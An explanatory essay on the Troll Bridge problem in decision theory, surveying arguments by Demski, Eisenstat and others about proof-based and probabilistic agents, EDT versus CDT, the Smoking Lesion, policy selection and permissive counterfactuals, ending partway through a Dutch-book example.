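Demski answered that he starts from things reasoners evidently do, such as judging how likely an unproved mathematical sentence is to be true, and looks for a standard for doing them well. He also wants to explain how an agent can get some things right the first time. For example, someone who has just learned the rules of chess can improve a good deal by thinking through possible games before playing any. Kosoy replied that the agent must have learned the rules from some sequence of experiences, and that leaving those experiences out of the problem can lead to questions that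 may not make sense.

An agent that refuses to cross the bridge would fail to meet a regret bound. Over the 10,000 rounds in the earlier example, it falls 101,000 points behind a program that always crosses, and the gap keeps growing at the same rate. But the usual bounds assume that rewards depend only on what the agent does, and in this problem they also depend on its reason for crossing. A method that relies on random exploration can't count on such a bound when the troll punishes every exploratory crossing.

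The two programmes have since moved closer together. *New Paper Infra-Bayesian Decision Estimation Theory* announces regret bounds for agents whose hypotheses describe the world only partly, which is the setting of Kosoy's infra-Bayesianism. The algorithm that achieves these bounds forms its beliefs much as a logical inductor does and then acts on them.

When Kosoy asked for a concrete case in which one of her agents would fail because it didn't respect logic, Demski said he had none and wasn't claiming that such agents are defective. He thought it quite plausible that they would handle Troll Bridge well, because they would eventually discard any hypothesis that led them to fail there. He objected that we could watch them succeed without learning what the correct reasoning is. He expects a very capable reinforcement learner to develop something like logical reasoning internally, and we could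 then ask how that reasoning overcomes the proof. He thinks anyone who wants to understand counterfactual reasoning needs an answer, though he did not insist that AI alignment depends on it.

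## Whether refusing to cross is a mistake

The bridge proof is valid once its suppositions are in the right order. Most of the debate is about whether an agent should use it to decide. The agent wants to know what would happen if it crossed, so it adds "I cross" to what it knows and works out what else must be true, including about its own reasoning. It concludes that its reasoning must have failed, and the troll punishes that failure.

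Demski describes this in *Troll Bridge* as treating an action as if it were an observation, which he considers the fundamental idea of EDT. The proof-based agent adds the action to its axioms, and the probabilistic agent conditions on it. In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, he uses "inferential theory" for the general view that we should reason about the consequences of an action exactly as we reason about new information. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) diagnose the same habit in EDT in *Functional Decision Theory*, under the heading "Conditionals as Counterfactuals".

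Treating one's own act as evidence about oneself is usually harmless. Someone who orders a third coffee may learn that they are tired, but this doesn't change how the coffee tastes. At the bridge, however, the outcome of crossing depends on what crossing reveals about the agent.

### The case for turning back

The commenter Gurkenglas thinks the reasoning sounds sane when put in ordinary words. The agent reasons that if it crosses, it must have proved that crossing is a good idea. Crossing is a good idea only if the agent's logic is consistent, so the agent must also have proved its own consistency, which only an inconsistent reasoner can do. The bridge would then blow up, so the agent had better not cross.

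This argument holds up when we write it out for the original proof-based agent, and it is shorter than the earlier derivation:

1. Suppose the agent crosses. By its code, PA proved either that crossing gives 10 or that crossing gives 0.
2. The universe never pays 0 for crossing, so a proof that crossing gives 0 would yield a proof that the agent doesn't cross. "If it crosses, it gets 10" would then follow in the empty sense. Either way, PA proves that crossing gives 10.
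3. The agent crosses if PA proves this, and PA can work that out from the code. So PA proves that the agent crosses and gets 10.
4. The universe pays 10 only if PA is consistent. So PA proves its own consistency.
5. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, PA is inconsistent, and the troll blows up the bridge.

PA can carry out all five lines because it can prove Gödel's theorem about itself. None of the lines uses the assumption that the agent has already proved crossing fatal. Some self-reference remains, since Gödel's theorem is a special case of Löb's, but it involves what PA can prove about itself rather than what the agent believes about the bridge.

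Another commenter defended the agent by comparing it to one that acts only when it can be sure its logic is consistent. Such an agent would never do anything, but the commenter argued that we wouldn't say it was reasoning badly, because the certainty it is looking for doesn't exist.

### Whether the agent controls arithmetic

Defenders of proof-based agents sometimes go further and accept that crossing determines whether PA is consistent. According to Demski, whether the problem counts against proof-based decision theory depends almost entirely on whether it is unreasonable for the agent to think it has control over PA's consistency.

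The commenter who made the comparison also wrote a speech for the agent, addressed to someone who reasons in PA and is watching a ball roll. If the ball stopped and also kept rolling, the agent says, PA would be inconsistent. The listener thinks this can't happen, but only because they trust PA to be consistent, which PA doesn't prove. The agent concludes that PA's consistency depends on the ball, and depends in the same way on any agent that might do what its source code implies it won't. The commenter thought this view wasn't obviously worse than Demski's, but wasn't sure it was right.

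Demski rejected the part about the ball, since PA does prove that no ball both stops and keeps rolling. But he didn't find it absurd in principle that an agent could control PA's consistency. His two objections were indirect. It seems absurd for the agent to be certain that the bridge will collapse, particularly when it in some sense believes this only because it believes it. Agents that think this way also seem to do poorly.

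Part of the disagreement is about the word "control". Gurkenglas described an agent that jumps off a roof if and only if it can (falsely) prove that jumping is wise, and asked whether it chooses to be insane by jumping. On this view, jumping is like casting the Killing Curse in *Harry Potter*, which may require a cracked soul but doesn't crack it. Another commenter said that the consistency of the logic controls the agent's behaviour, not the other way round. Demski agreed. He meant that the agent uses "if I cross, PA is inconsistent" to choose, just as it would if crossing could make PA inconsistent, not that it has a theory of causation. Supporters of CDT similarly complain that EDT acts as if correlation were causation, although supporters of EDT would describe it differently.

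A provable equivalence between two statements doesn't give an agent control over either. One commenter imagined a bridge that is safe if and only if the agent would decide to cross it. The reply was that someone who knows that a bridge is unsafe, and that they won't cross it, also knows that this equivalence holds, because both sides are false. Staying off is still right. This argument can't be made within PA about the equivalence between crossing and PA's inconsistency, because PA can't prove either side false. But anyone who trusts PA can conclude, reasoning outside it, that both are false.

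The best precedent for defenders of refusing to cross is the proof-based agent that cooperates with its twin, although neither choice causes the other. If that cooperation is wise, they can argue, the traveller should treat PA's consistency the same way. But rewriting the code that both twins run changes both choices, whereas replacing the traveller's code with "return cross" makes the traveller cross without affecting PA's consistency. This counts against saying that the traveller controls it, though a defender can answer that PA proved the equivalence between crossing and PA's inconsistency only for the original program.

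### Reasoning from the act back to its cause

In *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals*, Eisenstat objects that line 1 above reasons backward from the agent's act to the proof search that caused it. This is valid logic, but he says it isn't what we mean when we ask what would have happened. He contrasts it with reasoning on causal graphs, where we first cut the links between an action and its causes.

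Cutting the links at the bridge would leave the agent's confidence in its logic unchanged. An agent 99% sure of its reasoning would then value crossing at 9.8 and cross. But to cut the links, we have to know which facts come before the action, and PA doesn't record this order as a causal graph does. Any two theorems of PA are provably equivalent, so we can't use provable equivalence to determine which comes first. Eisenstat wrote in 2015 that logic did not yet have a good analogue of cutting links.

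One of Demski's readers thought that only an observer should make the inference. Someone who knows the agent's code and sees it start to cross should infer that its logic is inconsistent and expect an explosion. But while the agent is deciding, it should consider only what crossing would cause and ignore anything else crossing would imply. Demski replied that this was the problem he was trying to illustrate.

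Philosophers have proposed a similar division. Schwarz, in *A dutch book against CDT?*, discusses the suggestion that people deliberating should regard their acts as evidentially independent of the past. If the agent at the bridge did not treat crossing as evidence about its reasoning, it would cross.

As a general rule, this would make an agent do much worse in other problems. In Newcomb's problem, an EDT agent that followed it would take both boxes, and an accurate predictor would have left the opaque one empty. If the rule also covered logical connections, it would stop identical programs from cooperating. Anyone who holds that the agent should ignore some implications of its act still has to say which ones.

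### The queen sacrifice

Demski's own complaint is more about circularity than direction, and he first explained it with a chess example. A player can move her queen into danger and force checkmate in four moves. She reasons that only poor players put their queens in danger, and that a poor player would bungle the checkmate. She concludes that she would bungle the checkmate if she moved her queen there, so she decides against the move.

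Demski's principle was that we can't judge a move insane until we have worked out its consequences without assuming insanity. Otherwise we may reason in a circle, avoiding a move only because it looks insane when it looks that way only because we avoid it.

Gurkenglas wasn't persuaded. A player who has some evidence of a forced mate, but no proof, can reasonably rely on the rule of thumb that queen sacrifices usually fail. Skill also varies from day to day, so someone whose last few moves were foolish shouldn't trust their skill today, and they can work that out in advance.

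Gurkenglas added a more complicated case, in which a chess player's three subroutines vote on each move and nobody knows how much weight each vote carries. Timmy likes moving big pieces, Johnny likes good chess, and Spike tries to win given how the others behave. Moves A and B both begin a gambit. Johnny thinks the gambit would win 80% of the time if he played on alone, against 75% for the safe move C, but Timmy would ruin it if he had enough influence. Timmy gives A no support and B a little. If B wins the vote, Timmy may well have that much influence, so Spike should vote for A and against B. Spike seems right to judge a move by what its selection would reveal about the player.

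Demski agreed that it makes perfect sense to expect foolish moves to follow a foolish-looking one. He conceded that this inference isn't an example of the mistake he had in mind, and that if the reasoning at the bridge is like it, that reasoning makes sense too.

Demski still made a narrower claim, that the inference makes no sense if the *only* reason the move looks foolish is that foolish moves would follow it. The player then thinks the move is bad because she would play badly afterwards, and she thinks she would play badly afterwards because only a bad player would make such a bad move. Demski admitted that he had no natural example of this, but he thought it was a crazy way to reason.

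So the dispute depends on whether the agent has an independent reason to think it would cross the bridge only as a result of a failure.

### A calculated risk

The proof-based agent arguably does have a reason to think that crossing would mean it is inconsistent. Demski suggests the reason might be that the agent can't know crossing is safe and acts only on proofs, so it would never take the risk unless something had gone wrong. The five-line argument supports this, since it derives inconsistency from crossing without using the agent's low opinion of crossing. Demski could imagine concluding that this agent is more like the sane chess player than the crazy one.

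He thinks the probabilistic agent's reasoning is "absolutely circular", because that agent can cross as a calculated risk. It has no prior reason to think crossing is foolish, and even if it thought so, it shouldn't be 100% certain. Some payoffs that keep the three outcomes in the same order should make the risk worth taking, but none do.

Applying the five-line argument to this agent shows the circularity. If the agent crosses, either it assigned probability 0 to crossing, or it compared the two actions and crossing came out higher. An agent that is 99% sure of its reasoning, and expects to act on that confidence, would cross for the second reason, and the troll would let it pass. The argument stops there because nothing in the two programs rules this possibility out.

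The full derivation supposes that PA has already proved crossing fatal, which rules out the agent crossing unless its reasoning has failed. For the agent that weighs probabilities, crossing is therefore a sign of failure only because the agent rejects crossing, and it rejects crossing only because crossing is a sign of failure. Löb's theorem makes this circular argument a valid proof, but it doesn't give the agent an independent reason to reject crossing. The charge of error is therefore much stronger against this agent.

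### The Smoking Lesion

Long before Troll Bridge, decision theorists were arguing about how to treat actions that are symptoms of something bad but don't cause it. *Smoking Lesion* describes a problem in which smoking is strongly correlated with lung cancer, but only because a genetic lesion tends to cause both. Smoking itself does no harm, and the question is whether someone who enjoys it should smoke.

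Suppose smoking has a utility of 10, cancer has a utility of −100, and the lesion always causes cancer. If 80% of smokers and 20% of non-smokers have the lesion, then an EDT agent values smoking at 10 − 80 = −70 and not smoking at −20, so it doesn't smoke. Yet smoking would leave the agent 10 better off whether or not it has the lesion.

Demski compares the two problems point by point and has come to think of Troll Bridge as "the real smoking lesion":

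| | Smoking Lesion | Troll Bridge |
|---|---|---|
| Possible defect in the agent | A genetic lesion | An inconsistent logic |
| What the defect makes the agent do | Smoke | Cross |
| Harm that comes from the defect | Cancer | The troll blows up the bridge |
| Why the agent refuses | Smoking is correlated with cancer | A proof that crossing leads to disaster |
| Why the refusal looks wrong | Smoking doesn't cause the cancer | The agent has no business being certain of an explosion |

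He prefers Troll Bridge because he thinks the older problem, Smoking Lesion, is ill-posed. It assumes that people with the lesion smoke more than others. But if the people in it follow EDT, they have a reason not to smoke whether or not they have the lesion, so there is no basis for assuming the correlation. Troll Bridge doesn't need to assume a correlation, because PA proves it from the agent's code.

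The analogy with the smoking lesion is imperfect in two ways that Demski's list leaves out. The lesion causes cancer whether or not the person smokes, whereas an inconsistent agent that wades through the stream only gets wet. So smoking is the better choice with or without the lesion, but crossing is better only if the agent's reasoning is consistent. A CDT agent would smoke however likely it thought the lesion was, but would cross only if it thought its reasoning was likely enough to be consistent.

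The other difference makes the agent at the bridge look worse. An EDT agent that avoids smoking can cite hospital records that show less cancer among non-smokers, but the agent that refuses to cross has no record of explosions unless it explores.

### The psychopath button

The philosopher Andy Egan devised a case that avoids the first difference. A man can press a button that kills every psychopath. He would like a world without psychopaths, but he cares more about staying alive. He is fairly confident that he isn't a psychopath, but he also thinks that only a psychopath would press the button. *Troll Bridge* doesn't mention this case, but its own problem has much the same structure. In both, acting is a sign of a defect in the agent, and the defect makes the act fatal.

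Suppose a world without psychopaths is worth 10 to him, dying is worth −100, and he thinks there is a 1% chance that he is a psychopath. Pressing the button can't turn him into one, so under CDT the expected value of pressing is 0.99 · 10 − 0.01 · 100 = 8.9, and he should press. If 95% of people who press are psychopaths, the expected value under EDT is 0.05 · 10 − 0.95 · 100 = −94.5, and he shouldn't. Most people think he shouldn't press, so EDT seems to be right here and CDT wrong.

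*Egan and Agents* treats this as a dilemma, since Newcomb's problem and its relatives appear to count against EDT. It proposes testing whether EDT misleads by holding fixed a feature that matters to the outcome and is correlated with the act but not influenced by it. If we hold the lesion fixed, smoking is better whether or not the person has it, so EDT's advice not to smoke is a mistake. If we hold psychopathy fixed, the best act depends on whether the man is a psychopath. At the bridge, the best act likewise depends on whether the agent's reasoning works, so the test doesn't show that refusing to cross is a mistake.

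A defender of the agent can therefore appeal to the button. Most of us would refuse to press it, and we would do so because of what pressing would reveal about us. But Egan's story gives the man outside information about what sort of person presses. We can change the story to take that away. Suppose that 1% of people are psychopaths, who always press, and that everyone else presses only if EDT recommends it. The story then has two stable outcomes:

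- If everyone else presses, only 1% of those who press are psychopaths. Pressing is worth 8.9, so EDT recommends it.
- If nobody else presses, all of those who press are psychopaths. Pressing is worth −100, so EDT advises against it.

In the second outcome, ordinary people turn down something that is safe for them, and their only reason is that people like them turn it down. Demski kept this kind of circularity from the chess exchange, but here it involves no arithmetic. Nothing in the altered story pushes people towards the second outcome, whereas Löb's theorem pushes the agent at the bridge towards refusing to cross.

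### Whether self-knowledge would help

Supporters of EDT have an answer to the Smoking Lesion called the tickle defence. Suppose that the lesion makes people smoke by giving them a craving, or "tickle". Someone who notices the craving has already learned whatever it reveals about the lesion, and acting on it tells them nothing more:

P(lesion | smoke, craving) = P(lesion | craving).

Smoking is no longer evidence of a bad outcome for the EDT agent, so the agent smokes. Huttegger's *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* describes the general idea that sophisticated decision makers can break correlations between their acts and the state of the world by examining their own beliefs and desires. He argues that rational deliberation, properly understood, can achieve this, but he calls the proposal modest. EDT and CDT can still disagree when a decision maker doubts its own effectiveness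 as an agent.

Demski considers agents without introspection in *Smoking Lesion Steelman*, an attempt to repair the Smoking Lesion problem. Half of a population of robots love smoking and gain 10 from it, while the other half lose 1. A hunter has a list of the smoke-lovers and destroys them all, whether or not they smoke, and each loses 100. The part of a robot that forms beliefs has no information about which kind of robot it is in and can't observe the part that makes choices, so it has no tickle to notice.

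CDT smoke-lovers smoke, since smoking doesn't affect their fate. EDT smoke-lovers rarely smoke, because if they smoked freely, smoking would be evidence that they were going to be destroyed. The other robots smoke only through random exploration. If smoke-lovers smoked no more often than that, smoking wouldn't be evidence either way, and they would want to smoke more. They settle at one and a half times the exploration rate, where 60% of smokers are smoke-lovers and a smoke-lover values smoking at 10 − 60 = −50, the same as abstaining.

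Demski tentatively concludes that EDT and CDT would agree if agents could condition on every input to their decisions. Agents that can't, he suggests, will make mistakes under EDT, and CDT corrects these by cutting the connections that fuller self-knowledge would have screened off. He admits that the robots are badly designed, and a commenter argued that with different payoffs the same ignorance causes CDT to make mistakes.

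The agent at the bridge is ignorant of something about itself too, and no design flaw is to blame. Could it notice a tickle? It would need some inner sign T that tells it so much about its reasoning that crossing would add nothing. With F for "my reasoning has failed" and C for "I cross", it needs

P(F | C, T) = P(F | T).

But PA proves that the agent crosses only if its reasoning has failed, and an agent that respects logic gives that theorem probability 1 whatever else it learns. So P(F | C, T) = 1 for every sign T that leaves crossing possible. The craving can screen off the lesion because the link between smoking and the lesion is statistical and passes through the craving. No sign can do the same for the link between crossing and failed reasoning, because that link is a theorem. A sign that removed all doubt about the agent's reasoning would trigger the chicken rule, which the troll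 punishes.

*MIRI/OP exchange about decision theory*, a conversation between researchers at MIRI and the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, discusses this limit. Demski says that EDT and CDT do the same thing in the Smoking Lesion and that Troll Bridge is needed to tell them apart. Garrabrant says that "Bayesians get the tickle defense", so once both theories choose their policies in advance, they differ only for an agent with odd, non-Bayesian beliefs. Unfortunately, he adds, all agents have such beliefs. He thinks EDT is right for an ideal reasoner, while CDT is an uglier theory that works better for a less than ideal one. The probabilistic agent at the bridge doesn't fit neatly into this division, because it knows every consequence of PA's axioms, which is more than any real reasoner knows, and still can't use the tickle defence.

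In the chess exchange, Demski says that his defences of EDT elsewhere work for the chess player but not for the bridge. He doesn't explain why there, but his other writing suggests some reasons. *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* argues that almost any inferential theory will fail. Once an agent has proved that crossing leads to disaster, disaster follows validly from the supposition that it crosses, however well the agent knows itself. Another of his defences has the agent choose its policy before it observes anything. That can help when an observation causes the trouble, but an agent that respects logic has the bridge proof from the beginning.

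Demski also tried to work out when EDT and CDT agree. He proposed that certain self-aware agents should treat a fact as an effect of their choice if learning it would change the probability they assign to their own action. When a reader asked what this rule implies for the probabilistic bridge, Demski agreed that under it even PA's consistency seems to be an effect of crossing. He thought this causes the agent's trouble.

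## Crossing by limiting what the agent proves or uses

An agent that treats its own crossing as evidence might still get across if a proof that crossing is fatal never determined its choice. Every version of the derivation uses the same step: if PA proves that crossing is fatal, the agent won't choose to cross, so a crossing can only come from the chicken rule, exploration or an inconsistent logic. This step fails if the agent might choose to cross despite such a proof. The troll would then let it pass, and the derivation could no longer use Löb's theorem.

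### Believing proofs a little less than completely

The probabilistic agent gives probability 0 to anything PA refutes. Suppose it keeps a little doubt instead, so that even after PA has refuted "the agent crosses and gets 10", the agent gives that sentence a small probability δ. It also gives a probability of 1% to the case in which its reasoning has failed, it crosses, and the bridge blows up. Even with the proof in hand, it then values crossing at

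E[U | C] = (10 · δ − 10 · 0.01) / (δ + 0.01).

If δ is 2%, this comes to about 3.3, so the agent would cross despite a proof that crossing is fatal, and would get 10. The proof's conclusion would therefore be false. If PA is sound, no such proof exists, so the agent never has to disbelieve one.

If δ is 0.5%, crossing has a value of about −3.3. A proof would now stop the agent from crossing, and the derivation works again, provided PA can prove these values from the agent's code. The agent doesn't cross and gets 0.

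By ordinary standards, the agent with the smaller δ is the better reasoner. An agent that gives a refuted sentence a 2% chance will pay two cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if the sentence is true, and anyone who knows the refutation can sell it one. In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, Demski calls reducing δ "free money", because a looser agent loses a little and gets nothing in return. At the bridge, however, the smaller δ leaves the agent 10 worse off. Demski parodies the resulting advice as telling the agent to "hang loose in this one case, would you?" while respecting logic in general.

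There is also no principle for choosing how loose the agent should be. In the example, δ must stay above 1% only because of the payoffs and the chance of failure. If the agent lost 100 instead of 10 in the explosion, it would need to keep more than a 10% doubt about what PA proves. Demski finds the approach interesting and would like a principled reason for looseness in this case. But he wants a solution in which the agent crosses while fully respecting logic, which this agent doesn't do.

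The modified market in *Passing Troll Bridge*, where a rich trader can keep the agent crossing, is a worked example of looseness. Unfortunately, its limit on how many shares a trader can move can also protect a foolish belief. The post gives the example of a rich trader in the five-and-ten problem who bets heavily that anyone who takes the ten will be mauled by wolves. In the standard market, a proof that the ten is safe would let even a poor trader outbid this one. In the modified market, the limit would protect the wolf trader just as it protects the trader at the bridge, so the wolf trader could presumably hold out until its losses on exploratory rounds ruined it.

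### Choosing a policy before the proof arrives

Demski had tried a less drastic approach in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, where the agent fully believes its proofs but decides how to respond to them before finding them.

On round *n*, the agent has time to run a logical inductor's market for *n* days. It first looks at the prices after only f(*n*) days, where f(*n*) is much smaller than *n*, such as its logarithm. It uses these early prices to choose a policy, which is a program that takes the later prices as input and returns an action:

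```
m       = f(n)
best    = the policy p with the highest
              E_m[ U(x) | f(x) = m and policy(x) = p ]
policy  = a random policy if exploring, otherwise best
A(n)    = policy(prices on day n)
```

E_m is the expected value according to the prices on day *m*. The formula refers to an unspecified round *x* because *n* may be so large that the market on day *m* doesn't yet trade sentences about round *n*. With logarithms to base 2, rounded down, the agent on round 1,000,000 uses prices from day 19 and evaluates a policy by how well the policy should do on a typical round between 524,288 and 1,048,575. The list of policies also has to grow slowly. Otherwise the agent would tend to pick policies that look good only because the market has overestimated them.

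This works well when knowing more would lead the agent to choose badly. Suppose a predictor looks up a distant digit of π. If the digit is even, it asks the agent for 10. If the digit is odd, it gives the agent 100, but only if the agent would have paid in the even case. An agent that has calculated that the digit is even sees nothing to gain by paying. Before the calculation, though, a policy of paying is worth 0.5 · 100 − 0.5 · 10 = 45. If the digit is too hard to calculate in f(*n*) days, the agent adopts that policy and sticks to it even after the later market has calculated the digit.

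The bridge proof looks like the same kind of unwelcome knowledge. If the early prices favour crossing, the agent can choose the policy "cross, whatever the later prices are". Even if the theorem prover then finds a proof by day *n*, the agent still crosses, so the step from "PA proves that crossing is fatal" to "the agent won't choose to cross" fails. The policy has to ignore the later prices, because under the policy "take the action that the later prices favour", the proof could again determine what the agent does.

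Even so, Demski was fairly sure that policy selection doesn't solve Troll Bridge. For the agent's choice of policy to improve over time, f(*n*) has to keep growing, and then the early market eventually has the proof too. A slower f only postpones this. Suppose that the theorem prover finds the proof on day 1,000 and that prices adjust at once:

| f(*n*) | Age of the prices used on round 1,000,000 | First round on which the proof matters |
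|---|---|---|
| *n* (no early stage) | 1,000,000 days | 1,000 |
| √*n* | 1,000 days | 1,000,000 |
| log₂ *n* | 19 days | about 10³⁰¹ |

On round 1,000,000, the agent in the last row is still choosing its policies with beliefs from day 19, which mostly reflect whatever the traders happened to start with. It might refuse to cross out of ignorance, and it would be just as ignorant about every other problem it faced. The last row is therefore not a practical solution, even though no agent will ever face 10³⁰¹ bridges.

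The agent therefore has to choose its policy after its beliefs have become sensible and before it gains the harmful knowledge. For the digit of π, we can make this interval as long as we like by choosing a more distant digit. The bridge proof is short, so there may be no such interval. Demski calls policy selection "just a dirty trick", partly because it gives no guidance about f.

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, suggested in a comment on the post that the agent could add another stage, in which an even earlier market decides how to use the early one. Martín Soto, who had tried something similar, replied that extra stages protect the agent from more kinds of harmful knowledge but also lead to sillier decisions at the first stage. With logarithms, a four-day-old market would decide how to use the 19-day-old one. Soto thought no general solution was possible, because an agent can know exactly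 which information to ignore only if it has already thought about all of it or was lucky in its starting beliefs. *Doubts about Updatelessness* also treats policy selection as only partial updatelessness and reports growing doubt that full updatelessness is achievable.

Demski did draw a lesson about counterfactuals from the method. Someone outside a decision problem can substitute different agents and see how each one does, so "what would happen if it crossed" has a clear meaning. An agent inside the problem can't do this because it is one particular program. It can recover something close to the outsider's view by going back to an earlier state of its beliefs, when it didn't yet know what it would do. But that view differs for each amount of computing time, and Demski thinks none of them stands out as the correct one. At the bridge, an agent might value crossing at nearly 10 on day 500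 and at −10 on day 1,000, and his account doesn't identify which value reflects the real counterfactual.

### Deciding to stop thinking

People often get across by not thinking about it for long. In *All of Chantiel's Comments + Replies*, Chantiel describes doing this at the bridge: "I'm generally pretty reasonable, so I think I'll do fine if I cross". Chantiel would then stop thinking, knowing that some agents talk themselves out of crossing if they think for long enough.

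Demski asked under *Troll Bridge* what reasoning would lead the agent to stop. If the agent stops because it has seen the bridge proof, it has stopped too late. It also can't look at a few proofs and then decide whether to look at more, because the bridge proof is short enough to be among the first few.

In Chantiel's more definite version of the proposal, the agent uses EDT but has an extra action, "stop thinking about this", and periodically uses EDT to consider taking it. With luck, it notices that a line of thought is dangerous before reaching the harmful conclusion. Chantiel argued that such an agent could break the derivation. If it crosses, it may have done so because it sensibly avoided a train of thought, and not because of the chicken rule, so the troll has no reason to blow up the bridge. Chantiel wasn't sure whether some longer proof would still work against this agent.

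One of Demski's objections was that this is no longer ordinary EDT, which has to finish calculating its expected values before it can act. The proposal needs an agent whose beliefs improve as it thinks, such as one built on a logical inductor. That agent has to judge which thoughts are harmful using its early beliefs, which are poor. If it wrongly judges a useful line of thought to be harmful, it abandons it and never learns of the mistake.

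Stopping therefore runs into the same difficulty as policy selection. Because the proof is short, the agent would have to stop before its beliefs have had time to become reasonable. Armstrong asked in 2017 whether an agent could look for problems like the π puzzle at the very beginning and decide immediately what to do about them. Demski gave much the same answer, that the agent's beliefs aren't good enough at that point to detect such problems.

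### Undoing a harmful thought

Chantiel's other idea lets the agent make the mistake first. When a line of thought turns out badly, the agent restores the beliefs it had before, marks that line of thought as forbidden, and thinks about something else.

The difficulty is deciding when to undo a thought. An agent that undid every thought that lowered its expected utility would ignore all bad news. For example, it would forget that its brakes were failing and drive on. Chantiel suggested letting the agent choose its own rollback rule by its usual decision procedure. It would presumably see that a rule against all bad news leads to self-deception, and might settle on something like "roll back if you find any Troll Bridge proofs". Chantiel conceded that the agent might run into a harmful thought before it had a good enough rule.

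Demski doubted that an agent can restore its ignorance. If it goes back to exactly the same state, it will think the same thoughts and find the same proof. It therefore needs some change, such as the mark that forbids the old line of thought, but that change may let it work out what it has forgotten. For example, an agent that finds a note telling it not to think about what happens on the bridge has good reason to suspect that the answer was bad.

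The agent could avoid this by basing its decision about whether to roll back only on what it knew before the harmful thought. But then it doesn't need to have the thought, and the proposal reduces to stopping early.

Even perfect forgetting can backfire. Demski's example involves Omega, the usual name in these puzzles for a powerful predictor. Omega rewards one target action and punishes all others, but only if the agent has realised that this scheme exists. Agents that never think of it are left alone. To put numbers on it, suppose the reward is 10, the punishment is −10, and the target action costs the agent 15 to carry out:

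| What the agent does | Result |
|---|---|
| Never notices the scheme and carries on as usual | 0 |
| Notices it and takes the target action | −5 |
| Notices it and carries on as usual | −10 |
| Notices it, rolls back and carries on as usual | −10 |

Noticing the scheme lowers the agent's best available result from 0 to −5, so a rollback rule would undo that thought. But Omega punishes agents that have noticed, whether or not they remember it. After rolling back, the agent sees no reason to take an action that lowers its payoff by 15, so it carries on as usual and gets −10 instead of the −5 it could have got by remembering.

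Demski calls this "phony updatelessness". The agent uses the information to decide that it would rather not have it, then tries to pass for an agent that never had it. This can fool an Omega that checks only the agent's current beliefs.

The troll is arguably naive in this way. It cares about why the agent crosses, not what the agent used to believe, so an agent that forgot the proof and then crossed because crossing looked good would get the payoff of 10. Omega's scheme is therefore a reason not to rely on rollback in general, but it doesn't show that rollback fails at the bridge. The more serious problem there is that the agent may find the proof again or guess it from the gap in its memory.

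Chantiel was uneasy about Demski's preferred solution because it lets an agent expect a good result from crossing even when it can prove otherwise. Demski replied that Chantiel's proposals do the same, since an agent that stops thinking or rolls back also ends up with expectations that don't follow from everything its logic implies. He thinks any solution that gets the agent across needs a similar gap between its expectations and its logic. He would rather let the agent reason freely and let its counterfactuals differ from what it can prove. The agent would learn those counterfactuals from experience instead of deducing them.

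## Crossing by separating counterfactuals from proof

Demski's preferred way to get an agent across the bridge comes from Eisenstat, who presented Troll Bridge as an argument for CDT. Here CDT covers any theory whose counterfactuals are not simply conditional probabilities, whether they follow physical causes, logical dependence or something else. In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, posted in April 2021, Demski says he resisted the argument for a long time. He accepted that an agent with the right counterfactuals would cross, but he doubted that anyone could say which counterfactuals were right. He gradually realised that Eisenstat didn't think the argument required anyone to say this.

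### Counterfactuals as a separate kind of belief

Eisenstat would treat counterfactuals the way probability theory treats beliefs. The axioms of probability leave open how likely rain is and require only that beliefs fit together, so that someone who gives rain a 30% chance gives dry weather 70%. On this view, what an agent expects to get if it crosses is a basic belief, which it need not calculate from its other beliefs, and theorists should look for the few constraints that separate reasonable counterfactual beliefs from unreasonable ones.

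The counterfactuals that matter for decisions are the value estimates an agent uses to choose. Eisenstat's view does not share EDT's requirement that these estimates be conditional expectations. They differ slightly from the counterfactuals of everyday speech. Demski reads "if it had rained, we would not have come" as a conditional probability based on beliefs held before we came.

Write C(U | cross) for the counterfactual expectation of crossing, where this C has nothing to do with the earlier abbreviation for "the agent crosses". The agent's program is then very short:

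```
Agent A:  if C(U | cross) > C(U | don't cross),  return cross
          otherwise                              return don't cross
```

The program needs no chicken rule, because the agent can be certain that it won't cross and still have a counterfactual value for crossing.

In the earlier derivation for agents that weigh probabilities, a proof that crossing is fatal meant that the agent could cross only because of the chicken rule. With the new program, the proof still fixes E[U | cross] at −10, but C(U | cross) can stay at 10. The agent may then have crossed because crossing looked better, and the troll lets such an agent pass. Assuming that the proof exists therefore no longer implies that crossing leads to an explosion, so the derivation can't use Löb's theorem.

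### How little permissive CDT requires

Demski calls the minimal version of this view permissive CDT. It has a basic counterfactual C(A|B), meaning that A would be true if B were, and one axiom:

C(A|B) & B → A.

Under the axiom for counterfactuals, if A would be true given B, and B is true, then A is true. So someone who believes that crossing would give 10, but crosses and gets −10, was wrong. The axiom doesn't limit beliefs about actions the agent doesn't take. Any further axioms must be weak enough to let an agent take both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

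Demski leaves open which axioms are compatible with crossing the bridge, and even this one can stop the agent from crossing. Suppose the agent treats counterfactuals as sentences and gives them probabilities that respect logic, and suppose PA has proved that crossing gives −10. The axiom then implies that "crossing would give 10" and "the agent crosses" can't both be true, so their probabilities add up to at most 1. If the only possible payoffs are 10 and −10, crossing has a positive expected value only when "crossing would give 10" is more than 50% likely. The agent can therefore cross only if it thought it had a less than 50% chance of crossing.

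An agent that predicts its own choices well can't do that. If PA can prove that the agent always considers its actual choice more likely, then PA can also prove that the agent won't cross once it has the proof. "If it crosses, it gets −10" is then vacuously true, and the Löbian proof works again. The agent could avoid this by using plain numbers as counterfactual values instead of probabilities of sentences. A reader of Demski's post proposed something like this, and Demski replied that he had been leaning the same way.

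### Bets that a two-boxer always loses

Demski rejects permissive CDT because he thinks an agent that follows it can be Dutch-booked, meaning that it will accept a set of bets that together guarantee a loss. He first tried to construct such a set in *Dutch-Booking CDT* and published a more rigorous version in October 2020.

Consider Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor, $1 in the small box and either $10 or nothing in the large one. Suppose the agent thinks there is a 20% chance that it will take only the large box. If it does, the large box is certainly full, so the conditional expectation of taking one box is $10. An agent that reasons by physical causes holds the contents fixed and gives the large box a 20% chance of being full, so its counterfactual expectation is $2. The bookie can use this gap:

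1. Before the choice, the bookie offers a contract for $1. If the agent takes one box, the contract pays whatever the box contains minus $2. If the agent takes both, it pays nothing.
2. The agent values the contract by its ordinary probabilities. It has a 20% chance of collecting $8, so the contract is worth $1.60 and the agent buys it.
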